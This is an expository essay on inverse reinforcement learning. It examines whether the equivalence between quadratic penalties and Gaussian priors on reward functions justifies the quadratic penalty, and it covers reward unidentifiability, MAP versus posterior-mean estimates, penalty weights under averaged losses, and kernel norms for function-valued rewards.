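# Quadratic penalties as Gaussian priors on reward functions, and what that equivalence justifies

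## Recovering a reward from behaviour, and the case for a quadratic penalty

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores taking action $a$ in state $s$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists some of the people who need to infer the reward instead: labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health economists who study doctors' treatment decisions, and engineers who record expert drivers and want a reward that reproduces the driving.

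Many different rewards fit the same behaviour equally well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on recovering rewards from behaviour, identified this as a key issue. A common remedy is to add a penalty, a term in the fitting procedure that counts against some rewards more than others. One popular penalty grows with the squared distance between the reward and a chosen target. This quadratic penalty is well known to correspond to a Gaussian prior, a bell-curve distribution over rewards centred on the target, and the correspondence is sometimes used to argue for it over other penalties.

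### States, actions and values

For a driver at a junction without traffic lights, the state $s$ is everything relevant at that moment, namely the position and speed of the driver's car and of the cars around it. The action $a$ is what the driver does next, such as waiting or going. Each action leads to a new state, in which the driver acts again. Later rewards count for less, because a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

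A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Two other quantities, $Q$ and $V$, measure long-run value. $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$ plus the discounted value of everything that follows. $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ before choosing an action.

Real drivers do not always take the best action, so most modern IRL assumes a soft-optimal policy, under which better actions are more likely but never certain. In Kang's presentation, with small changes of notation, three equations define it:

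$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_b \exp Q(s,b)},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_b \exp Q(s,b).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states the action might lead to. The last formula is a softened maximum, which always lies between the largest $Q$ in the state and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

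Economists derive these equations by assuming that the agent maximises reward plus a random shock that only the agent sees, while computer scientists assume that the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. Kang proves that the two models give the same $Q$ and the same policy once their scales match, so an observer could not distinguish them using only a record of states and actions. Identifying the reward itself raises a similar problem.

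### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

Shrink the junction to a single choice. A driver arrives once, either waits or goes, and the story ends there, so that $Q$ is simply $r$. Let waiting be worth 1 and going be worth 0. The soft-optimal driver waits with probability

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}}\approx 0.73.$$

If waiting is instead worth 101 and going 100, both exponentials grow by the same factor, $e^{100}$, which cancels, so the driver still waits 73% of the time. An observer who watched a million such drivers could estimate the difference between the two rewards precisely but would learn nothing about their absolute level.

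The level doesn't matter for predicting this one choice, but it does matter once somebody uses the reward elsewhere. Suppose the city builds a car park beside the junction, and the reward for parking, known from some other source, is 50. A driver with rewards of 1 and 0 will almost certainly park, while a driver with rewards of 101 and 100 almost certainly won't, even though the two were indistinguishable at the old junction.

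The same thing happens with long sequences of choices. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every $Q$ by $c/(1-\gamma)$, and the softmax formula cancels it as before. A constant is also only the simplest case of a much larger family of invisible changes, potential shaping, in which the added amount varies with the state. More data does not help with any of this: Cao, Cohen and Szpruch describe the reward as unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. (Under the older assumption that the expert always acts optimally, things are worse still. A reward of zero everywhere then explains any behaviour whatever, because every policy ties for best.)

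One solution, commonly used by econometricians, is to pick an anchor action in each state and assume a value for its reward. In a classic study of bus maintenance that Kang cites, the anchor is "replace the engine", whose cost the modeller specifies in advance. At the junction, setting the reward for going to 0 would mean that the reward for waiting had to be 1. Machine-learning researchers more often leave all the rewards free and add a penalty.

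### Penalties, priors and posteriors

A penalised fit chooses the reward that minimises

$$L(r)+\lambda\,\Omega(r),$$

where $L(r)$ is small when the reward explains the behaviour well, $\Omega(r)$ is the penalty, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the penalty counts. At the junction, take $\Omega$ to be the sum of the two squared rewards. Among all pairs that differ by exactly 1, the cheapest is 0.5 for waiting and −0.5 for going. The behaviour gave no reason to prefer that pair to 1 and 0. The preference comes entirely from the penalty.

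Bayesian statistics handles the same difficulty in the language of probability. It needs three ingredients.

The likelihood $P(D\mid r)$ is the probability of the recorded behaviour $D$ if $r$ were the true reward. For a soft-optimal agent, it is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions. Some versions add a parameter for the agent's competence. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) multiplies $Q$ by a number $c$ that represents confidence in the demonstrator. In this model, the demonstrator chooses at random when $c=0$ and nearly always takes the best available action when $c$ is large.

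The prior $P(r)$ is a probability distribution over rewards that represents how plausible each one was before the behaviour was observed. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions three options. A uniform prior suits someone who knows only the range of the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior suits someone who prefers rewards close to particular values. (The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, with density proportional to $\exp(-|r|/b)$ when its centre is zero.) A Gaussian prior has a centre, which is its mean, and a precision, which is the inverse of its variance. The higher the precision, the more tightly the prior is concentrated around its centre.

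The posterior $P(r\mid D)$ combines the two by Bayes' rule, $P(r\mid D)\propto P(D\mid r)\,P(r)$, and measures how plausible each reward is given the observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir used this rule in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to derive a distribution over reward functions from an expert's actions. At the junction, the likelihood is the same for the reward pairs (1, 0) and (101, 100), so any difference in their plausibility comes from the prior, just as it came from the penalty earlier.

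Most applications want one reward and not a distribution, and there are two standard ways to extract it. The posterior mean is the average of all rewards, weighted by posterior probability. The MAP estimate (short for "maximum a posteriori") is the reward with the highest posterior density, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) writes as

$$r_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_r\big[\ln P(D\mid r)+\ln P(r)\big].$$

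The posterior mean and the MAP estimate coincide when the posterior is symmetric around a single peak, and can differ when it is skewed. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason to favour the MAP estimate in IRL, namely that the posterior mean includes a possibly infinite number of rewards whose policies contradict the demonstrations. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim showed that most earlier IRL algorithms fit the MAP framework.

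Reversing the signs in the MAP formula turns it into a minimisation of two terms, one for fit and one for the prior. This has the same form as the penalised fit above, and the argument for the quadratic penalty starts from this resemblance.

### Three families of penalty

The penalty pulls the reward towards a target $r_0(s,a)$, which may be zero everywhere or a reward that somebody designed.

The quadratic penalty, also called the Tikhonov penalty, adds up squared deviations from the target:

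$$\Omega_{2}(r)=\sum_{s,a}\big(r(s,a)-r_0(s,a)\big)^2.$$

A quadratic penalty is four times as large for a deviation of 2 as for a deviation of 1, so it discourages large deviations strongly and tiny ones hardly at all. Applying it to regression coefficients, with the target at zero, gives ridge regression.

The L1 penalty adds up absolute deviations:

$$\Omega_{1}(r)=\sum_{s,a}\big|r(s,a)-r_0(s,a)\big|.$$

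With an absolute-value penalty, a deviation of 2 adds only twice as much as a deviation of 1, and small deviations are penalised at the same rate per unit as large ones. Fits with this penalty tend to have many deviations of exactly zero, so statisticians call it a sparsity penalty, and using it in regression gives the lasso.

The third family, the $f$-divergences, measures how far apart two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are:

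$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. In IRL the two distributions are often occupancy measures, which record how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair. One would then be the expert's and the other the learner's.

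### The argument for the quadratic

In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) makes the case for the quadratic penalty unusually explicitly. His data include both considerate and aggressive drivers, and he wants the recovered reward to lean towards a target he designs, which weighs the car's own progress against its effect on its neighbours. To do this, he adds a quadratic penalty to IQ-Learn, an existing method that learns $Q$ directly and recovers the reward from it. He writes that other penalties are available, but that the quadratic is "uniquely characterized by its Bayesian equivalence to a Gaussian prior over the function space".

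A later passage of the thesis goes through the alternatives. Put together, the two passages make an argument with five premises.

1. The quadratic penalty is exactly a Gaussian prior on the reward.
2. An L1 penalty forces the recovered reward to agree exactly with the target at most state-action pairs and to depart from it sharply at the rest. That misstates a target meant as a soft preference.
3. KL divergence compares probability distributions, and rewards are not probability distributions. Converting them with a softmax would distort the meaning of the target.
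4. Other $f$-divergences could take a non-zero target, but they share the quadratic's Bayesian reading only in the Gaussian limit, and they bring extra settings and asymmetries with them.
5. The quadratic penalty makes the inverse problem well-posed. In the classical sense of the word, a solution exists, there is only one, and a small change in the data changes it only a little.

The conclusion is that the quadratic penalty is the right choice.

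Koev gives two further reasons for the quadratic penalty that don't depend on the Bayesian argument. It is smooth, which helps numerical optimisation, and it matches a term already in IQ-Learn. When IQ-Learn uses the chi-squared divergence, its objective contains the average squared reward on the expert's data, and Koev treats this term as a quadratic penalty with a target of zero. On that view, his contribution is to add a second penalty with a more informative target.

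"Uniquely" in the quoted sentence could mean that no other penalty corresponds to a *Gaussian* prior, or that no other penalty has an equally good Bayesian interpretation of any kind. Under the first, weaker meaning, the quadratic is special only to someone who already has a reason to want a Gaussian prior.

### Translating a penalty and justifying it

The argument conflates two questions. The first is whether a penalty can be translated into a prior, that is, whether there is a distribution under which the penalised fit and the MAP estimate are the same reward. This can be settled mathematically, without any evidence about drivers. The second is whether anyone has reason to hold that prior. In the junction example, evidence for it might be the rewards of other drivers in other towns, if those clustered around the target in a bell curve about as wide as $\lambda$ implies.

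*Testing Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2017) explains that reading a penalty as a prior gives access to the whole posterior, and hence to interval estimates, and supplies a decision-theoretic rationale for the estimate. But it treats the prior's suitability as a separate question to be settled using the data. The paper considers penalties of the form $|\beta|^q$ on regression coefficients $\beta$, where $q=1$ corresponds to a Laplace prior, and examines whether $q=1$ is appropriate.

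Gribonval and Machart, in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, describe an "erroneous reverse reading" of Bayes' rule. The rule turns a prior into a penalty, and the erroneous reading infers from the penalty that the method works especially well when the unknown follows the matching distribution. They give a counterexample. Suppose $D$ unknown numbers are drawn independently from a Laplace distribution and observed through $n$ random linear measurements, with $n$ smaller than $D$. The prior that matches the L1 penalty is then true by construction, yet plain least squares performs better unless $n$ is at least roughly 15% of $D$.

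Astronomers have had the same dispute over the L1 penalty. In *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective*, Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013) defended using this penalty to fill gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Critics had objected that L1 implies a Laplace prior, whereas the radiation is Gaussian under standard theory. Starck and colleagues replied that the method requires the map's coefficients, sorted by size, to decrease quickly, but does not require a Laplace prior. They checked that the coefficients do decrease quickly in nine years of satellite data. They had a stake in the method, but that doesn't affect the logical point that a mismatch between a penalty's corresponding prior and the world doesn't by itself prove the penalty will fail.

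Unlike these two cases, the next compares only Gaussian priors, varying just their content. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) asked language models to guess the coefficients of regression models, then centred the prior on the average guess instead of zero. On four of five datasets this improved predictions for a population unlike the training one, by up to 7.9% in mean squared error. As controls, they repeated the fits after assigning the guesses to the wrong variables or randomly flipping their signs. A quadratic penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior whichever centre is used, but they traced the benefit to the match between each guess and its own variable. On this view, even the usual centre of zero has content. Langseth and colleagues call it a "statement of ignorance", and point out that pulling an estimate towards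 any centre reduces bias only if that centre is nearer the truth than the unpenalised estimate was.

That experiment had an advantage over IRL because its predictions could be compared with outcomes. Nobody observes the true reward of a human driver, so in IRL a bad prior can go unnoticed for much longer.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, a prior is a belief about the reward that produced the data, and that belief can be mistaken. Koev describes his target as the designer's preference about what the car *should* value, regardless of what the drivers in the dataset valued. Statistics on other drivers are irrelevant to such a preference. The designer would instead have to explain why departures from the target should become more objectionable with the square of their size, and how much driving data it should take to override the target.

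## How a quadratic penalty becomes a Gaussian prior

Translating a quadratic penalty into a Gaussian prior takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose there are only finitely many state-action pairs, so that the reward function is a list of $J$ numbers, $r=(r_1,\dots,r_J)$. (A reward that varies with a continuous speed is not such a list, and there the algebra needs more care.) Give each number an independent Gaussian prior with centre $m_j$ and variance $\tau^2$:

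$$P(r)=\prod_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\tau^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r_j-m_j)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).$$

The MAP estimate maximises $P(D\mid r)\,P(r)$. The same reward minimises the negative logarithm of that product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log\big[P(D\mid r)P(r)\big]=-\log P(D\mid r)+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_{j}(r_j-m_j)^2+\frac{J}{2}\log(2\pi\tau^2).$$

The last term does not contain $r$, so it does not affect which reward is optimal. The other terms give the penalised fit $L(r)+\lambda\,\Omega_2(r)$, where $L(r)=-\log P(D\mid r)$, the penalty's target is $m$, and $\lambda=1/(2\tau^2)$.

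The steps also work in reverse. For any $\lambda>0$, $\exp(-\lambda\,\Omega_2(r))$ is, up to a constant factor, a Gaussian density with variance $1/(2\lambda)$. A heavier penalty therefore corresponds to a narrower prior.

The penalty is quadratic because the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic. Other priors give other penalties. *Bayesian Regularization* (Polson and Sokolov, 2019) lists four pairs of priors and penalties, including the Gaussian with ridge regression and the Laplace with the lasso.

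### What the penalty weight means

The formula $\lambda=1/(2\tau^2)$ holds when $L$ is exactly the negative log-likelihood. Statisticians often use a plain sum of squares for $L$ instead, which changes $\lambda$.

Suppose that a driver, on $n$ separate occasions, rates how much waiting is worth. Each rating $y_i$ equals the true reward $r$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The negative log-likelihood is then $\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i(y_i-r)^2$ plus a constant. Multiplying the whole objective by $2\sigma^2$ leaves the minimum where it was and gives

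$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-r)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}(r-m)^2.$$

So the weight on the penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate:

$$\hat r=\frac{\sum_i y_i+(\sigma^2/\tau^2)\,m}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

The prior has the same effect as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra ratings, all equal to $m$. For example, with three ratings that average 2, a noise variance of 1 and a prior of $N(0,1)$, the prior counts as one extra rating of zero, so the estimate is $6/4=1.5$.

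Observed choices have no noise variance $\sigma^2$, but the confidence parameter $c$, which multiplies the rewards inside the softmax, has a similar effect. For a single choice, the likelihood depends only on the products $c\,r_j$. With a target of zero, the penalty in terms of those products is $\sum_j (c\,r_j)^2/(2c^2\tau^2)$, so $1/c^2$ takes the place of $\sigma^2$. Doubling the driver's assumed reliability ($c$) and halving the prior's standard deviation ($\tau$) would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. A penalty weight therefore means little without the scale of the rewards and the assumed reliability of the driver.

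The prior need not treat the rewards as independent or equally uncertain. A general Gaussian prior has a centre $m$ and a precision matrix $K$, the inverse of its covariance matrix. Its density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,(r-m)^{\top}K\,(r-m)\right),$$

so its penalty is half of $(r-m)^{\top}K(r-m)$. Diagonal entries of $K$ set how strongly the penalty holds each reward to its centre, and off-diagonal entries link rewards to one another. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for waiting at two neighbouring junctions, with centre zero and

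$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad r^{\top}Kr=r_1^2+r_2^2+(r_1-r_2)^2.$$

Under a plain sum of squares, the pairs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both have a penalty of 2. With this $K$, the penalty for $(1,-1)$ is 6, because the prior now makes similar rewards at the two junctions more likely (their correlation is 0.5). The matrix has to be positive definite, meaning that every departure from the centre has a positive penalty. A penalty of $(r_1-r_2)^2$ alone would not meet this condition, since adding 100 to both rewards would leave it unchanged. The matching "prior" would be flat in that direction and could not integrate to one.

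### Where the penalty came from

Mathematicians adopted the quadratic penalty to stabilise unstable equations. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014) credits it to Tikhonov's *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* (1963). David Phillips developed a similar approach for integral equations in the West, according to *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018), and some authors name the method after both men. Polson and Sokolov present Tikhonov's formulation as already allowing a non-zero reference point, so centring a penalty on a designed target is not a new idea.

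Polson and Sokolov give a small example of the instability. Two unknowns satisfy

$$\beta_1+\beta_2=2,\qquad \beta_1+(1+\epsilon)\beta_2=2+\delta.$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0$, the solution is $(2,0)$. If a measurement error raises $\delta$ to 0.001, the solution jumps to $(1,1)$. If we add a quadratic penalty centred on zero, with a weight of 0.01 against the sum of squared errors, both versions of the data give answers within 0.01 of $(1,1)$. This benefit comes from the curvature of the penalty and requires no belief about $\beta$. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* takes the same view of penalties in general. It treats the MAP reading as one interpretation among others and uses no probability distribution over the unknown.

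Ridge regression followed in statistics. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, studied regressions with strongly correlated predictors, where least squares tends to return coefficients that are far too large. They added a constant $k$ to the diagonal of the matrix that least squares inverts, which amounts to adding the penalty $k\sum_j\beta_j^2$ to the sum of squared errors. They proved that, whatever the true coefficients are, some $k>0$ gives a smaller expected squared error than least squares, but a good $k$ depends on those coefficients. If each coefficient has its own constant (after rotating the predictors to make them uncorrelated), the best constant is the noise variance divided by the square of that coefficient's true value.

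This looks much like the Bayesian weight, with a fixed unknown in place of the prior variance. Hoerl and Kennard themselves noted that each ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/k$. For readers who disliked treating the coefficients as random, they also gave an equivalent description in terms of constraints. So the equivalence has been known for over half a century, and people who knew about it did not think that using the penalty required believing the prior.

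### The data term has to be a log-likelihood

The derivation set $L(r)$ equal to $-\log P(D\mid r)$. Many IRL methods minimise something else, such as the gap between the expert's score and the best achievable score. One can still add a quadratic penalty and find the minimum, but an arbitrary measure of fit usually isn't a negative log-likelihood. A likelihood must, for each reward, assign the possible behaviours probabilities that sum to one.

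Suppose one driver arrives at the junction and waits, and the rewards for waiting and going have independent $N(0,2)$ priors. Under the softmax, the MAP estimate is about 0.52 for waiting and −0.52 for going, which implies a 74% chance of waiting. Dropping the softmax's denominator as if it were a constant changes the estimate to 2 and 0, which implies an 88% chance. Without the denominator, the likelihood term increases with $r_{\text{wait}}$ even when $r_{\text{go}}$ rises by the same amount, so the pairs $(1,0)$ and $(101,100)$ no longer fit the data equally well.

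It is easy to overlook that a likelihood's normalising constant can depend on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir include the constant when they define the likelihood of an action, but omit it in their proof that their sampling algorithm is fast, as though it were the same for every reward. Choi and Kim keep the full softmax denominator in their version. But when they recast five older algorithms as MAP estimation, they define the likelihood only as proportional to the exponential of each algorithm's measure of fit, and for several of these measures the missing constant would vary with the reward. Only one of the five, maximum margin planning, gets a Gaussian prior, while the other four get a uniform one. IQ-Learn, the method that Koev extends, needs a separate proof to establish whether its data term is a log-likelihood.

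The opposite extreme is to assume an expert who never errs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) puts a Gaussian prior on a finite list of rewards, one per state, and gives an observed action probability one under any reward that makes it optimal. Those rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The posterior is the Gaussian restricted to those rewards, and finding its peak means minimising a quadratic subject to linear constraints, a convex problem that standard software solves reliably. Multiplying the penalty by ten would not move the peak, because there is no graded measure of fit to trade it against. But the prior's centre matters a great deal. If ties count as optimal, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, so with a prior centred on zero, the posterior would also peak at zero.

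### Sums, averages and the size of the dataset

The weight $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ belongs to a sum over the data. Machine-learning code usually minimises an average, so that the loss stays on the same scale as the dataset grows. Dividing the earlier objective by $n$ gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-r)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2}(r-m)^2,$$

and the matching weight is now $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$. For the three ratings it is 1/3, and the estimate is $2/(1+\tfrac13)=1.5$, as before.

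If we now collect 300 ratings that again average 2 and leave the weight at 1/3, the estimate is still 1.5, since the formula depends only on the average and the weight. Bayes' rule with the original $N(0,1)$ prior gives $600/301\approx1.993$. It would give 1.5 from 300 ratings only if the prior variance were 1/100.

| Ratings, averaging 2 | Estimate with the weight fixed at 1/3 | Standard deviation of the prior that this implies | Estimate with the $N(0,1)$ prior |
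|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 1.935 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.993 |

A fixed weight on an averaged loss therefore implies a prior that narrows as data arrive, although a prior should be set before seeing the data. It also makes the error bars unreliable. With 300 ratings, the posterior under the implied prior has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the ratings' own average is ten standard deviations from the posterior mean.

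A fixed weight can still be reasonable when a designer wants a target to keep its influence however much driving data comes in. But then no amount of data will override the target, and no single Gaussian prior describes what the designer is doing.

Sometimes the penalty is itself an average over the data, as with IQ-Learn's squared-reward term, which Koev treats as a quadratic penalty. Multiplying the objective by $n$ shows that each state-action pair gets a precision proportional to the number of times it occurs in the data. A pair that the experts visited 500 times has 500 times the precision of a pair they visited once, and a pair they never visited has none. Because these precisions depend on the data, nobody could have specified the prior before seeing the data.

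### The peak of the posterior and its average

The penalised fit returns the MAP estimate, and everything above applies only to that estimate. With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood and the log-prior are both quadratic, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mode, the MAP estimate, is also its mean. Hoerl and Kennard could therefore call the ridge estimate a posterior mean, while Polson and Sokolov call it a posterior mode.

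Choices are different. Go back to the driver who waited once, and let $d=r_{\text{wait}}-r_{\text{go}}$. The two $N(0,2)$ priors give $d$ a prior of $N(0,4)$, and the likelihood of waiting is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. The MAP estimate solves

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}=\frac d4,$$

which gives $d\approx1.04$. The posterior is skewed to the right, because one observed wait counts heavily against large negative values of $d$ and hardly at all against large positive ones. Its mean, by numerical integration, is about 1.21.

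The gap between the MAP estimate and the posterior mean changes predictions. The next driver with the same rewards waits with probability 74% under the MAP estimate and 77% under the posterior mean. Averaging the probability over the whole posterior gives 70%, lower than both, because the posterior still gives some probability to rewards under which drivers prefer to go. Fitting with a quadratic penalty yields only the MAP estimate, which isn't enough to compute this average.

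The MAP estimate also depends on which variable is used to describe the unknown. Suppose an analyst keeps the same prior and observation but works with the driver's probability of waiting instead of the reward difference. Changing variables stretches some parts of the density and squeezes others, which moves the peak to a waiting probability of about 98%. Each estimate is the most probable value on its own scale. The quadratic penalty selects the peak on the reward scale, but the Gaussian prior alone doesn't justify preferring that scale.

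More data shrinks these differences. If 73 of 100 such drivers wait, and all share the same rewards, the MAP estimate is about 0.98 and the mean about 0.99. But IRL datasets often contain many states that the expert visited only once or twice.

### Which estimate to use

Ramachandran and Amir return the posterior mean, and a theorem supports this choice. If the transition probabilities are known, the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. Averaging this sum over the posterior gives the same result as applying the weights to the posterior mean reward. So the policy that does best under the posterior mean also has the highest expected value under the posterior.

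The mean reward and the most probable reward can favour different actions. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that going is better than waiting by 1, and a 40% chance that waiting is better by 3. The most probable reward favours going. But the expected loss from going is $0.4\times3=1.2$, against $0.6\times1=0.6$ for waiting. The mean reward correctly favours waiting, because it depends on how much better each action might be as well as on the probabilities.

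The theorem assumes that the prior and the likelihood are right, that the dynamics are known, and that expected value is what matters. Someone who wants to avoid rare disasters might choose differently. Ramachandran and Amir also claim the result for every $p$-norm of the losses across starting states, which is more than their proof supports. The proof covers the loss from any one starting state and the sum over all of them, but not the largest loss, whose expected value also depends on whether losses in different states tend to occur together.

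Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean includes rewards that are inconsistent with the demonstrations, so the policy it produces can be inconsistent with them too. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the expert always tries to move right. The algorithm knows the three middle rewards and has to estimate the two at the ends. The MAP reward reproduced the expert's policy, but the posterior mean led to the wrong action in the leftmost state, even though they had centred the prior on the true rewards.

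That last point is weaker than it looks, because they also restricted the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, while the Gaussians had a standard deviation of 1. Cutting off the tails leaves the peaks of the two priors at the true values, 0.1 and 1, but moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54, so only the MAP estimate started from the right answer. This objection doesn't apply to a second version with a uniform prior, where the posterior mean did even worse, with wrong actions in two states.

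The argument is also inconsistent about whether the expert can make mistakes. A softmax likelihood assumes the expert can, so rewards under which a demonstrated action was a mistake still have nonzero likelihood. But Choi and Kim count those rewards as inconsistent with the data. If the expert never errs, the likelihood should rule them out, as it does in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*. When the expert's whole policy is known, the rewards that make it optimal satisfy linear inequalities, so any average of them does too. The posterior mean would then make the expert's policy optimal, and the objection would no longer apply.

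Choi and Kim's experiments mostly favour the MAP estimate over the posterior mean. In simulated grid worlds, they drew the true reward weights from a Gaussian and compared the two estimates using the same prior and likelihood. With the true Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate was slightly closer to the true weights in all four settings where both methods ran (an error of 0.83 against 0.86 in the smallest). Its policies also lost less value in all four (0.16 against 2.21 in the smallest and 0.77 against 0.90 in the largest). Choi and Kim describe the MAP estimate as consistently better on both measures. With a uniform prior, however, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings (an error of 3.27 against 4.45 in one), while the MAP estimate lost less value in three.

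The Gaussian results seem odd because the exact posterior mean minimises expected squared error and, by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, expected loss of value. Two features of the experiment could explain them. The simulated expert acted optimally, while the likelihood assumed softmax errors. Also, the "mean" was an average of random samples from a procedure that Choi and Kim found slow to converge. Either would be a practical reason to prefer the MAP estimate without refuting the theorem.

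Another simulation used a car race with an expert who likes speed. The expert took about 20 steps to reach the goal, the MAP policy about 25, and the posterior-mean policy about 33. Both methods greatly overestimated the expert's weight on speed. The true weight was 0.10, but the MAP estimate was 0.29 and the posterior mean was 0.32.

A later survey, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents Choi and Kim's case only as a suggestion that the MAP estimate could be the better solution. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the MAP estimate and the posterior mean as alternative ways to estimate the expert's reward. A quadratic penalty gives only the MAP estimate. Anyone who adopts a Gaussian prior to maximise expected reward needs the posterior mean. With choice data, computing that mean requires sampling or integrating over the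 posterior, because minimising a penalised loss only approximates it.

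## What changes when the unknown is a function

The reward for waiting at a junction depends on the speed of the oncoming car, which varies continuously. The equivalence between penalties and priors treated the reward as a list of numbers. To use it here, an analyst could round speeds to the nearest 10 km/h, or to the nearest 1 km/h, and give each rounded speed its own entry. The choice of rounding is arbitrary, so the answer should converge as the grid gets finer. It does with some priors, but with others, including the one given by the simplest quadratic penalty, the same formula corresponds to a different belief about the reward on every grid.

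### Why the density disappears

A density is probability per unit of volume. For $J$ rewards, $\exp(-\lambda\,\Omega_2(r))$ works as a density because $J$-dimensional space has a uniform measure of volume, under which a ball has the same volume wherever it is. Infinite-dimensional function space has no analogous measure, and *MAP Estimators and Their Consistency in Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Problems* (Dashti, Law and colleagues, 2013) starts from this fact.

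A packing argument shows why. In a space with infinitely many perpendicular directions, a ball of radius 1 contains infinitely many balls of radius 1/4, one centred half a unit from the large ball's centre along each direction. The small balls don't overlap, because their centres are about 0.71 apart. A uniform measure would give them all the same volume. If that volume is positive, the large ball has infinite volume. If it is zero, the whole space has zero volume, since countably many such balls cover it.

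When the reward is a function, "the prior density is proportional to $\exp(-\text{penalty})$" has no literal meaning. The Gaussian prior still exists, but it needs a different definition.

### Gaussian processes and kernel norms

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A mean function $m(x)$ and a covariance function $k(x,x')$, also called the kernel, specify it completely. One common kernel is $k(x,x')=\exp(-|x-x'|/h)$, where the length scale $h$ sets how far apart two points must be before their values become nearly uncorrelated.

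Suppose the reward for waiting, as a function of the oncoming car's speed, has mean zero and this kernel with $h=10$ km/h. A driver rates waiting at 2 when the other car is doing 50 km/h, and the rating has a noise variance of 1. The posterior mean is then 1 at 50 km/h, about 0.37 at 60 km/h and about 0.05 at 80 km/h. A single rating has changed the estimate at every speed, by an amount that the kernel determines. With $n$ ratings $y$ at points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the general formula for a zero-mean process is

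$$\hat r(x)=k(x,X)\,(C+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,$$

where $C$ is the matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$ and $k(x,X)$ is the row of covariances between $x$ and the observed points.

The matching penalty uses the same kernel. On a finite set of points, a Gaussian prior with covariance matrix $C$ gives the penalty $r^{\top}C^{-1}r$, which never decreases as points are added. Its least upper bound over all finite sets of points is the squared kernel norm $\|r\|_k^2$. The kernel norm is also called the RKHS norm, after the "reproducing kernel Hilbert space" of functions for which it is finite. It is infinite for functions that vary too abruptly for the kernel.

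Kimeldorf and Wahba proved in 1970 that the posterior mean is also the function that minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\|f\|_k^2 .$$

Machine-learning researchers call this second procedure kernel ridge regression. Its weight is the one found earlier for an averaged loss, with the prior variance now inside the kernel. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018) describes two research communities that developed these methods almost independently, one using Gaussian processes and the other using kernels without any prior. A later monograph, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025), attributes the agreement to a common geometry, in which both methods estimate an unknown value by projecting it onto the space that the data span.

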